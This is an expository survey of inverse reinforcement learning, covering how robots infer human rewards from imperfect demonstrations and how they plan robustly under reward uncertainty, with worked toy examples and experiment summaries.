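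A single known task isn't enough for the first stage, because the learner could explain any behaviour on it by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, since no single belief of this kind can explain the person's behaviour on all of them. They also try restricting the beliefs so that any outcome the person expects must be one that some real action could produce. Both measures made the recovered beliefs more accurate in simulation, though the restriction helped only if the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

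One experiment tested reward inference on a small grid with a simulated user who had wrong beliefs about the transitions. Maximum-causal-entropy IRL failed to learn the reward when given the real transition model, but learned it accurately when given the user's recovered beliefs. Another method, which estimated the reward and the beliefs together from the same behaviour, did better than a random policy but much worse than recovering the beliefs first and then inferring the reward.

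In the study with people, 12 players tried to land a spacecraft between two flags in the video game Lunar Lander. They tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity. Their actions best fit a model of the game running at a slower speed. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out which state the player expected to reach with each key press and chose the action that would actually lead there. With the assistant, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. They also changed actions 84 times a minute instead of 18. Agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

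These results suggest that the players had systematic false beliefs and that the method found something close to them. The study measured only how well the assistant helped, so it is not direct evidence about reward inference with real people. In tasks with continuous states, the models of belief had at most seven adjustable parameters, so they could represent a wrong game speed but not an elaborate misunderstanding. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, which suits an operator with some practice better than a beginner.

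### Separating what people want from how they err

Reddy and colleagues needed tasks with known rewards because behaviour alone doesn't show which part of it comes from the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that if a learner infers both the reward and the person's way of choosing from one stream of behaviour, degenerate explanations always remain, even if the learner is biased towards simple ones.

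Suppose the person in the kitchen example takes the detour on 95% of their walks. So far we have explained this with a reward of −1 per step, −5 for the rug, and β = 1, which means the person tends to pick better routes. But the Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the return, so it gives the same 95% for a person with β = −1 and every reward reversed, who enjoys each step, loves the rug, and usually picks the route they like less. The 95% also fits someone who has no preferences and turns left at the door 95% of the time out of habit. All three explanations fit any number of walks equally well, but they imply very different robot behavior. For example, a robot that maximized the reversed rewards would drive up and down on the rug.

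Preferring simpler explanations doesn't single out the sensible one. The reversed explanation differs from it by only two minus signs, and the habit explanation is simpler than both because it needs no reward or planning.

We dismiss the reversed person because of what we already know about people, not because of anything in the walks. The walks also don't show which of several plausible explanations is right. Someone may take the detour because they care about the rug, or because they greatly overestimate the chance of spilling. Learning from behaviour can still work despite the theorem, but somebody has to supply an assumption about how people make mistakes. Reddy and colleagues got theirs from the tasks with known rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases from data in a separate step, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

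Steinhardt and Evans show how much the expert assumption can matter. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she does it on the last possible day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only reduces the reward. Procrastination fits *hyperbolic discounting* better, in which a cost or reward t days away counts for, for example, 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Suppose the work costs 1 and brings a reward of 8 four days later. Working today is worth −1 + 8/5 = 0.6. Working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 8/6 = 0.83, so Alice waits. She makes the same calculation each day until the last, when she works because 0.6 is more than the 0 she would get from not working.

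Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on this case with two models of Alice. The first allowed only for random mistakes, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did the task, this model treated the whole sequence as noise and returned to roughly its prior. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

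Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a learner can infer rewards better from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal expert if it knows the demonstrator's type of irrationality, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone using a joystick for the first time gets better during the recording session. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) asked what a learner can infer from a demonstrator who is also learning. In their first example, one button gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the wrong fruit. If ε is 0.5, the buttons do the same thing, so an experienced user will press either and the observer learns nothing about their tastes. A newcomer who gets an apple and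 presses the same button again has shown that they like apples.

Watching a demonstrator who is still learning can also help with the ambiguity from potential shaping, in which different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four such rewards. A demonstrator who already knew the environment behaved identically under all four, so an observer could not tell the rewards apart. One who was still learning reacted to each reward as it arrived, and with β = 5 the observer became practically certain of the true reward over 500 trajectories. This requires the observer to simulate how a person would have learned under each candidate reward.

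Observers that ignore a demonstrator's learning infer the reward poorly. On a 5 by 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, Giles and Chan tested an observer that treated a learning demonstrator as an experienced one. After 181 trajectories, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above its initial 4%. Its inferences were worst for the early trajectories and improved as the demonstrator's behaviour settled, which Giles and Chan take as a justification for the common practice of letting people try out a system before recording begins. An observer that modelled the learning but had some details of it wrong usually did well.

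These demonstrators were simple reinforcement learning programs, so the experiments don't show how closely an observer has to model a real person's learning. On the grid, a learning demonstrator was more informative than an experienced one at β = 2 but less informative at β = 10.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues use only the bound ε on each demonstrator's shortfall, without modelling their mistakes. For each person, their method finds every reward under which the shortfall is at most ε, and then it keeps only the rewards found for every demonstrator.

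Suppose two people walk through the two-route kitchen. Ana always takes the detour, and the engineer thinks she is within 1 of the best return. The detour falls short of the best return by 2 − w when w is below 2, so her walks are consistent with any w of at least 1. Ben always crosses the rug, and the engineer thinks he is within 2 of the best return. Crossing falls short by w − 2 when w is above 2, so his walks are consistent with any w up to 4. To fit both people's walks, w must be between 1 and 4. If the engineer had treated both as perfect experts, only w = 2 would have fitted.

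This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming part of the answer. Someone who reliably chooses what they like less is far from optimal under their own reward, so a tight bound rules that explanation out. But the bound has to come from outside the data. If the true w is 5, Ben falls short by 3, and a bound of 2 excludes it. The result doesn't reveal the error, because the range from 1 to 4 looks reasonable. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

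They prove two guarantees about how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward the method accepts. The first depends on the demonstrators' skill. The shortfall is at most the distance between the states and actions the optimal policy visits and those some mixture of the demonstrators visits, plus the average of the demonstrators' suboptimality bounds, weighted by the same mixture. If the distance is 0.1 and every bound is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.15. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but for every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's bound must be tight enough to rule it out.

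On their 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, Kim and colleagues tested a sequence of demonstrators who each knew one more shortcut than the last. Their method's shortfall fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all 20, while a maximum-entropy method's fell from 0.594 to 0.330. They then tested the approach on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made wrong calls to the rest. The model learned with their method scored a correct answer above one with at most a single mistake 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

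Maximum-entropy methods do poorly here because they tend to give higher rewards to whatever people do often. With all five demonstrators included, four of them handle any given tool wrongly, so the most common behaviour is a mistake. The test was designed to be hard for maximum entropy, and operators on a real robot would usually get most steps right. Kim and colleagues also chose the bounds for simulated demonstrators, which is easier than choosing them for an unfamiliar person using a joystick.

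### How wrong the model of the person can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate are pessimistic about this, while Hong and colleagues are cautiously optimistic.

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors about the demonstrator each standard model tolerates when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates none. For a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the answer depends on what the reward is for. If the reward only has to give the correct optimal policies in the same environment, the learner tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often, which excludes an operator whose joystick can't make the best move. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the learner tolerates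 only a wrong β.

A wrong β is harmless only if the learner does not fix the scale of the reward in advance. Suppose the person's true β is 2, with a step cost of 1 and a rug cost of 5. A learner that assumes β = 1 and estimates both costs from several kitchens will find 2 and 10, which lead to the same plans. If it instead fixes the step cost at 1, as in the kitchen examples, it will find a rug cost of 8. It will then go round the rug when the detour takes 6 extra steps, although the person would have crossed.

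The most worrying of these theorems concern the transition model and the discount factor. If the learner is even slightly wrong about either, Skalse and Abate can't guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two rewards are nearly unrelated. This happens because, as when a robot takes a reward to a new kitchen, large rewards can cancel at one slip rate but not at another. If someone values a safe carry at 100 and a slip at −1,900, the average is 0 at a slip rate of 5%, but a learner that thinks the rate is 6% calculates −20.

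Skalse and Abate also show that small changes in behaviour can correspond to large changes in the reward under any continuous model. The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. Someone who takes the detour 50.1% of the time seems to prefer it slightly, but at 49.9% they seem to prefer the direct route. Those are opposite rewards on a scale that ignores how strong preferences are. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people are unlikely and suggest excluding very small rewards.

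Hong and colleagues start with bad news of their own. If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. Their construction gives the person a strong attraction to tiny intervals around exactly the actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way, so they look for conditions that exclude it and arrive at this bound:

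expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c comes from strong log-concavity, which roughly requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least c as the reward weights change. If an action becomes less likely as a weight increases, it then can't become more likely as that weight increases further.

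In the two-route kitchen, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the detour. If w is known to lie between 0 and 5, c is about 0.045, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the error in w to about 0.67, which is useful. If w could be as high as 10, c falls to about 0.0003 and the bound allows an error of about 7.7. At such high values of w, the person would take the detour almost every time, and we would have to infer how much they care from differences as small as that between 99.9% and 99.99%. The condition therefore favours people who sometimes choose differently.

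The bounds for particular biases are much looser. Hong and colleagues show that if a person has false beliefs about transitions, the divergence is at most 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With five actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1,000 times the error, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 10, which is too loose to be useful. Still, the bound shrinks to zero as the beliefs improve, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out any such guarantee in their setting.

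The two papers reach different conclusions because they set the problem up differently:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of rewards | Any | Limited in advance |
| Several rewards fit the data equally well | Counts as error | Excluded by assumption |
| Error in the model of the person | Worst case over all rewards | Average over the states visited, for the true reward |
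| Difference between two rewards | How differently they rank policies, ignoring scale | Distance between their weights |

Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a single best-fitting reward, which fails in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and object that two sets of weights can be close together and still rank policies very differently. These are fair criticisms of the theorem as a guarantee. But an engineer often knows a few relevant features and a sensible range for each weight, and then the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's proofs can't occur. The optimistic bound is more relevant for a robot that only has to learn a rug penalty, but I expect the pessimistic theorems to better describe a learner that tries to infer everything someone cares about from their behaviour.

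Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in experiments. On three small grids with a 30% chance of slipping, they simulated people who underestimated that chance or cared too much about the near future, and the reward error grew smoothly with the divergence. They then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position. As Hong and colleagues gradually changed its model of the player from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy, the error in the inferred position shrank.

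This is the best evidence here that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number between 0 and 1, the ten players were merged into one policy, and each change to the model moved it directly towards the right answer. Researchers who improve a model of human behaviour without knowing the answer may fix one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out.

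The two papers agree that a small error in a learned reward may lead to poor performance in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measure error in the weights because, without knowing where the robot will work, they can't bound how much a small error in the reward will reduce its performance there. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and planning conservatively in case the reward is wrong.

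## Planning when the reward is uncertain

A robot with a posterior over rewards still has to pick one route. The robot that watched a single detour in the two-route kitchen gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.20 and 0.71 to a rug cost w of 0, 1 and 5. In a new room, the direct route again takes 3 steps and crosses a rug, but the way round takes 7. Going round takes 4 extra steps, so crossing is better if w is 0 or 1, and going round is better if w is 5.

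### Planning with the average reward

If the robot wants the highest expected return and will learn nothing more about the reward, it can replace the whole posterior with its mean. Ramachandran and Amir have a short proof. For a fixed policy π, let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The return under a reward R is:

V^π(R) = Σ d(s) R(s), summing over all states

The visits depend on the policy and the transition model but not on R, so averaging over the posterior changes only the rewards:

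E[V^π(R)] = Σ d(s) E[R(s)] = V^π(E[R])

This holds for every policy, so the policy that does best under the mean reward also has the highest average return over the posterior. It has the lowest expected regret too, because regret is the best possible return under R minus V^π(R), and the average of the best possible return does not depend on the policy.

In the new room, the mean of w is 3.75. Crossing has an expected return of −6.75 and going round returns −7, so the robot crosses, even though it assigns a 71% probability to the detour being better. Crossing returns 1 less than going round if w is 5, but 4 more if w is 0 and 3 more if w is 1.

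The proof assumes that the visits are the same for every R, which is false if the robot can still learn. If the person calls out when the robot nears the rug and the robot turns back, the number of visits to the rug depends on how much the person minds. In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to the deployment phase of apprenticeship learning, where the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence about R.

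In their example, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes a batch. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two staples, as they do whenever θ is below 1/3, so a robot that began with a uniform prior over θ now has a mean θ of 1/6. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If it plans with the mean θ, it makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average.

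That batch is the best one for every θ below 4/9, so knowing the exact value of θ would not change the robot's choice. In the room with the rug, knowing w would help. If w is 0 or 1, the robot already takes the best route, but if w is 5, it would switch to the detour and save the equivalent of one step. The posterior probability that w is 5 is 0.71, so knowing w is worth 0.71 steps per trip on average.

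### Worst cases and regrets

If the posterior is right, the theorem leaves no reason for extra caution. But the posterior depends on a prior and a model of the person, either of which can be wrong. Mistakes about the reward also don't average out over time the way bad luck does. For example, if w is 5, the robot that crosses loses a step on every trip.

A *worst-case* planner picks the route with the highest return under that route's least favourable candidate. A *minimax-regret* planner compares each route with the best route under each candidate, and picks the route whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) lies between the mean and the worst case. It is the policy's average return over a fixed share of the posterior in which it does worst, such as the worst 10%.

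| Rule | Crossing | Going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −6.75 | −7 | Cross |
| Worst-case return | −8 | −7 | Go round |
| Largest regret | 1 | 4 | Cross |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −8 | −7 | Go round |

CVaR leads to the same choice as the worst case here because w = 5 has far more than 10% of the probability and so makes up the whole tail. The robot would cross only if CVaR averaged over at least the worst 94% of the posterior.

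Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that adding the same amount to every option under a given candidate reward changes nothing for a planner that maximises the mean, but can reverse a worst-case planner's choice. Suppose the engineer scores both routes relative to crossing. Crossing then scores 0 under every candidate and going round scores w − 4, which is −4 at worst, so the worst-case planner crosses. If the engineer instead scores both routes relative to going round, going round scores 0 and crossing scores 4 − w, which is −1 at worst, so the planner goes round. The table gives the second answer because it fixes the cost of a step in advance, which makes the detour's return certain.

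Regret avoids the problem by comparing each route with the best one for the same candidate. It can also favour mixing routes. A robot that crosses on 80% of trips has an average regret of 0.8 whether w is 5 or 0, which is lower than the regret of 1 it risks by always crossing. But regret is still sensitive to unlikely candidates. If a fourth candidate, w = 50, is added with a probability of 0.1%, the largest regret from crossing jumps to 46 and the robot goes round. The mean of w rises only to 3.80, so a robot using the mean rule still crosses.

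Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, add two objections to minimising the largest regret over the feasible set. The engineer has to limit the size of the rewards, because otherwise every policy has infinite regret, and nobody has worked out how the choice of limit affects the answer. The policy is also hard to compute in general. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests minimax regret as future work for a related problem, in which a system trains on a stand-in reward and the engineer is unsure how closely that reward correlates with the true one.

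Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, but they argue that the usual prior for it is biased, because a uniform prior over rewards is not uniform over behaviour. Suppose an engineer with no information about rugs gives w a uniform prior from 0 to 10. In the original kitchen, the detour is better for every w above 2, so the learner assumes an 80% chance that the person prefers the detour before seeing any demonstrations.

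They replace this with priors under which every policy the expert might show is equally likely beforehand. They then average the feasible rewards into a single *centroid*, give an explicit formula for it, and plan with it. This follows from the same theorem as before, since planning for the average over a set of rewards means planning with the average reward. The new prior is neutral about behaviour, but it depends on the environment where the demonstrations took place, so the same engineer could start with a different prior in a different environment. It also gives no extra weight to sensible behaviour, though an engineer who knows something about people might want it to.

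### Trading average return against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose a point between the extremes. Their method, BROIL, maximises:

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 this is the mean rule, and with λ = 0 the score depends only on the tail. In the room with the rug, crossing scores −8 + 1.25λ and going round scores −7, so the robot crosses if λ is above 0.80.

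The authors chose CVaR partly because it is practical to compute. The *value at risk*, which is the return at the edge of the tail, ignores how bad things get beyond that edge, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. CVaR can be written as a maximum over one extra number σ:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E(the amount by which the return falls below σ) / (size of the tail)]

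The return is linear in the visits d(s), as in the proof above, so the problem becomes a linear program over the visits and σ. BROIL solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One test used a prior and no demonstrations. A factory's machines pass through four stages of wear, and at each stage the planner can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The mean rule never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and a tail of 1%, the planner always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes did so at the second and third. Settings between these two slightly reduced the average return and greatly improved the tail.

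Another test used a grid of red and white squares with unknown penalties and one demonstration that stayed on white. The robot then had to find its way from a corner the demonstrator never visited, where the shortest path crossed red. Its path depended on which quantity's tail the planner measured. When BROIL used the return itself, it took a shortcut through one red square, because the penalty for white squares might be nearly as large and would add up over a longer path. When it used the return minus the demonstrator's return, it avoided red for small λ, because the demonstrator's return already included penalties for white squares but none for red.

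*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that a planner that compares itself with the demonstrator in this way imitates them where the posterior is uncertain. It can outperform the demonstrator by visiting states more often when the posterior strongly indicates that they are good, and less often when it strongly indicates that they are bad.

Brown and colleagues scored every policy against the same posterior that BROIL planned with, so their results show that the optimisation works, but not that the posterior was right. The grid experiments with QVIRL did include the true reward. In them, Bajgar and colleagues planned for the worst tenth of each posterior as well as for its mean. Scores again run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for optimal behaviour.

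| Posterior and rule | True reward | Average over reference posterior | Worst tenth of reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk, the reference, planning for the tail raised the score in the worst tenth by about 2 points and lowered the average by about 4. With QVIRL, it raised the worst tenth by under 1 point and lowered the average by 17. With the overconfident AVRIL, it raised the score under the true reward from −22 to 37. In these grids, planning for the tail helped most where the posterior was worst, but the robot still scored far below one that planned for the mean of a better posterior.

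### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers often write a reward function by hand, and the robot usually takes it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat it as evidence about what the engineer wants, in the same way that IRL treats a demonstration. They call this *inverse reward design*. The engineer has some training environment in mind and tries to write a reward that produces good behaviour there:

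P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment)

Suppose the engineer writes a reward of −1 for each step and nothing about rugs. If they had a bare corridor in mind, this reward would have been equally good whatever the true rug cost w, so the posterior over w stays at the prior. If they had the two-route kitchen in mind, the reward sends the robot across the rug, which an engineer who minded rugs would have noticed. In the kitchen case, if they considered only this reward and one that sends the robot around the rug, the posterior with β = 1 is 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03 for w = 0, 1 and 5, the same as if they had walked across the rug themselves.

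This suggests a shortcut for larger problems. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer might have written. Instead, the robot can plan with the written reward in the training environment, treat the result as β demonstrations, and run maximum-entropy IRL on them. Someone who trusts the engineer more sets a higher β, so that the result counts as more demonstrations.

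Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their main experiment in a grid called Lavaland. The engineer's training map had dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps added lava on 5% of the squares. The researchers compared a robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning over sampled rewards against one that took the written reward literally, and counted the runs in which each entered lava. When lava had its own feature, the literal robot drove through lava that lay on a short path, while the other robot reliably avoided it.

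In a second version, two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but on the test map one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The written reward relied on one sensor. The cautious robot could not tell from the training data which one the engineer meant to rely on, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

In the more realistic versions, the robot received 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and had no lava feature. The method still worked well when the engineer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. It did worse when the engineer first trained a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier often labelled some of the lava as target before the inference could account for it.

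In preliminary tests, the planner was much more robust when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. With the step-by-step method, a single sampled reward has to be pessimistic about only one kind of terrain, not all of them. The best reference point for scoring in these tests was the average features of the training environment. The authors expect the best choice to vary from case to case, since their test maps closely resembled the training map.

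### When caution becomes paralysis

In Lavaland, the only measure is how often the robot enters lava, and everything unfamiliar is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as carefully. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of risk-averse planning as choosing actions whose reward has low variance across the posterior. This criterion penalizes an action for possible rewards above the mean as much as for those below it.

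Avoiding unfamiliar things loses little as long as there is a familiar way round. Suppose a delivered mug is worth 15, standing still is worth 0, and someone lays a new mat in the doorway that both routes pass through. The robot assigns a 2% probability that the person hates having the mat stepped on, with a penalty of 20. Every delivery could then score below −10, so a worst-case planner never delivers another mug. A planner that judges each route by its worst 10% of outcomes goes round the rug, with a score of 4, and a planner that uses the mean crosses the rug. Brown and colleagues make the same point with an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy motorway because it considers only unlikely disasters.

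The mat also shows that a tail-based rule can make the robot too cautious if the tail is too small. When the robot averages over the worst 10% of cases, a 2% chance of a penalty of 20 adds 4 to the average penalty for every route. When it averages over the worst 2%, the same chance adds 20, and the robot stands still.

The planners can also be too incautious, because every rule in the table looks only at rewards the learner treats as possible. If the engineer had allowed w to be 0 or 1 but not 5, the worst-case planner, the regret planner and the CVaR planner would all cross the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue represents what the engineer wants, so every reward the learner considers would be wrong.

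Sampling causes a smaller version of this problem. Planners for large problems use a sample of rewards from the posterior, and a reward that has a 1% probability is missing from a sample of 50 about 61% of the time. A worst-case planner may therefore avoid the vase with one sample and brush past it with another, even though the posterior is the same.

### Judging whether the demonstrations are enough

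A robot that knows how much it could lose can ask for more demonstrations before it starts work. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of demonstrations sufficient when:

P(regret of the robot's policy ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

In the room with the rug, with ε = 0 and α = 95%, suppose the robot plans for the mean. After one demonstrated detour in the original kitchen, it would cross, with a 71% chance of some regret, so it fails the test. After two detours, the mean of w is 4.64 and the robot would go round, but it still fails because the chance of regret is 9%. After three, that chance is about 2% and the robot passes.

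For larger problems, Trinh and colleagues sample rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. For each sampled reward, they compute the policy's regret and divide it by the regret of a robot that acts at random. An ε of 0.3 then means that the robot's regret may be at most 30% of the random robot's, whatever the units of the reward. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the value at the chosen confidence level. Because a finite sample can underestimate this value, they take a slightly higher one. With 1,000 samples and α = 95%, they would take about the 961st value instead of the 950th, which makes it 95% certain that the estimate is not too low.

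They compared the regret test with two common stopping rules. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts a held-out set. The experiments covered a grid, a driving game, Lunar Lander, and a robot arm task with a pit of lava. In the grid and the driving game, the regret test was almost always right about when to stop, and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The no-change rule stopped earlier than the regret test in those two tasks, by a median of 12%, but often too soon. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations all showed the same thing. In the two continuous tasks, the regret test needed fewer demonstrations than either rule.

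The test also stayed above 95% accuracy until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, though its rate of wrongly declaring sufficiency exceeded 5% once about 20% were suboptimal.

Eleven people then tried the three rules without knowing which one the robot was using. They demonstrated actions in the grid and the driving game until the robot signalled that it had enough demonstrations, and then rated the resulting policy from 1 to 5.

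| | Regret test | No-change rule | Held-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in rating were not. Participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, probably because people chose instructive states while the simulation picked states at random. Participants made mistakes in 14% of demonstrations in the grid and 8% in driving.

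Trinh and colleagues contrast these figures with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee, which on the same grids requires about 65,000 demonstrations to reach an ε of 0.5 and 1.6 million to reach 0.1. The gap is real, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for any true reward that is a weighted sum of the features, while the regret test depends on the accuracy of the prior and the model of the person.

The learner in the coffee example would pass the regret test, because it misjudged what the person could do with the joystick and became almost certain that they liked spilling. The test is better at detecting what the demonstrations didn't cover. If the robot also computes its regret in the hall with the vase, where it gives v = 0 and v = 5 equal probability, it has a 50% chance of losing 2 steps and fails the test, however many kitchen demonstrations it has seen. It then needs to ask for a demonstration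 in the hall.

### Choosing the next demonstration

The value of one more demonstration depends on where the person gives it. After seeing one detour, the robot expects to save 0.71 steps per trip if someone tells it w. If the person gives another demonstration in the original kitchen, there is a 74% chance of a detour, which would raise the mean of w to 4.64 and make the robot go round. Otherwise the robot keeps crossing. The expected saving from this demonstration is 0.47 steps per trip. It rises to 0.54 in a room where the detour takes 3 extra steps, because the person's choice there distinguishes w = 1 from w = 5 more sharply. If the detour takes 10 extra steps, the person almost certainly crosses whatever w is, so the expected saving is below 0.01.

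This calculation takes a lot of computation for larger problems because it plans again after every possible demonstration. A common substitute is *expected information gain*, the average amount by which a demonstration would reduce the entropy of the posterior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one of which measures information about the reward itself. In the new room, that version would give a positive value to a demonstration that separates w = 0 from w = 1, although the robot crosses in both cases.

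Their other version, PAC-EIG, measures information about the robot's mistakes. For each state and each alternative action, it sorts the robot's current choice into one of three classes: no worse than the alternative, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. If the loss in every state is below that threshold, the total loss over the task is less than ε. The method then asks for a demonstration from the starting state expected to be most informative about these classes.

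Earlier methods could waste the expert's time. A 2009 method requests demonstrations from the state where the learner is least sure of the expert's action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues construct an example with two states. In the first, the best action is certain but its reward could be 5 or 7. In the second, both actions are worth 2 or 3 and the learner doesn't know which is better. The method scores the states 1.0 and 0.86, so it chooses the first, where the learner already knows the best action. A 2023 method chooses states where the expert's action is hard to predict. In a grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave, all the actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert picks at random. The method requested demonstrations from the jail every time, and the learner learned nothing. With both versions of information gain, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations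 in all 16 trials.

On a 10 by 10 grid with only two starting squares, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the robot visits it reached zero regret by the 50th query. The unweighted version did no better than the other methods. On an 8 by 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, an older method that asks about the state with the highest plausible regret did about as well as both new methods. Trinh and colleagues combined that older method with their stopping test and needed about 13% fewer demonstrated states than with random selection.

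PAC-EIG also has the first guarantee for active IRL with a noisy expert. While the robot's policy is not yet good enough, there is always a state where one more answer from the expert gives at least a minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually run out. The bound on the number of demonstrations is extremely loose. For a grid with 100 states and four actions, with β = 4, γ = 0.9, and ε and the allowed failure probability both at 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion.

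When the learner can change the environment, it can apply the same idea to whole environments. Villin and colleagues bound the robot's loss in each available environment by the overall uncertainty about the reward multiplied by the information that environment would give, relative to what the learner has already gathered in the same directions. The environment with the largest bound is where the robot could do worst, and also the most useful place to ask for a demonstration. In theory, the learner needs a long opening round through all the environments before it can trust these estimates, but the method worked well in experiments with a much shorter one.

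All of these methods rely on the posterior to show where the learner is ignorant. On small grids, Bajgar and colleagues used three posteriors to choose up to 30 starting states by information gain about the reward. The states chosen with QVIRL were nearly as good as those chosen with the reference sampler. With AVRIL, whose posterior is too narrow, results stopped improving after 10 states.

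## Separate demonstration and deployment phases

The methods so far, including the tests for when to stop asking for demonstrations, treat the person as doing a task while a learner watches. A person who knows that the robot will act on what it sees may demonstrate differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this formally in 2016 and found that the expert assumption can fail even when the person is perfectly skilled.

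### A game in two phases

Their model is an assistance game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. At the start, the person's reward parameter, θ, is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. In the learning phase the players take turns, and each sees what the other does. The payoff is the total reward from both phases under θ. A demonstration therefore earns some reward itself and also changes what the robot does later.

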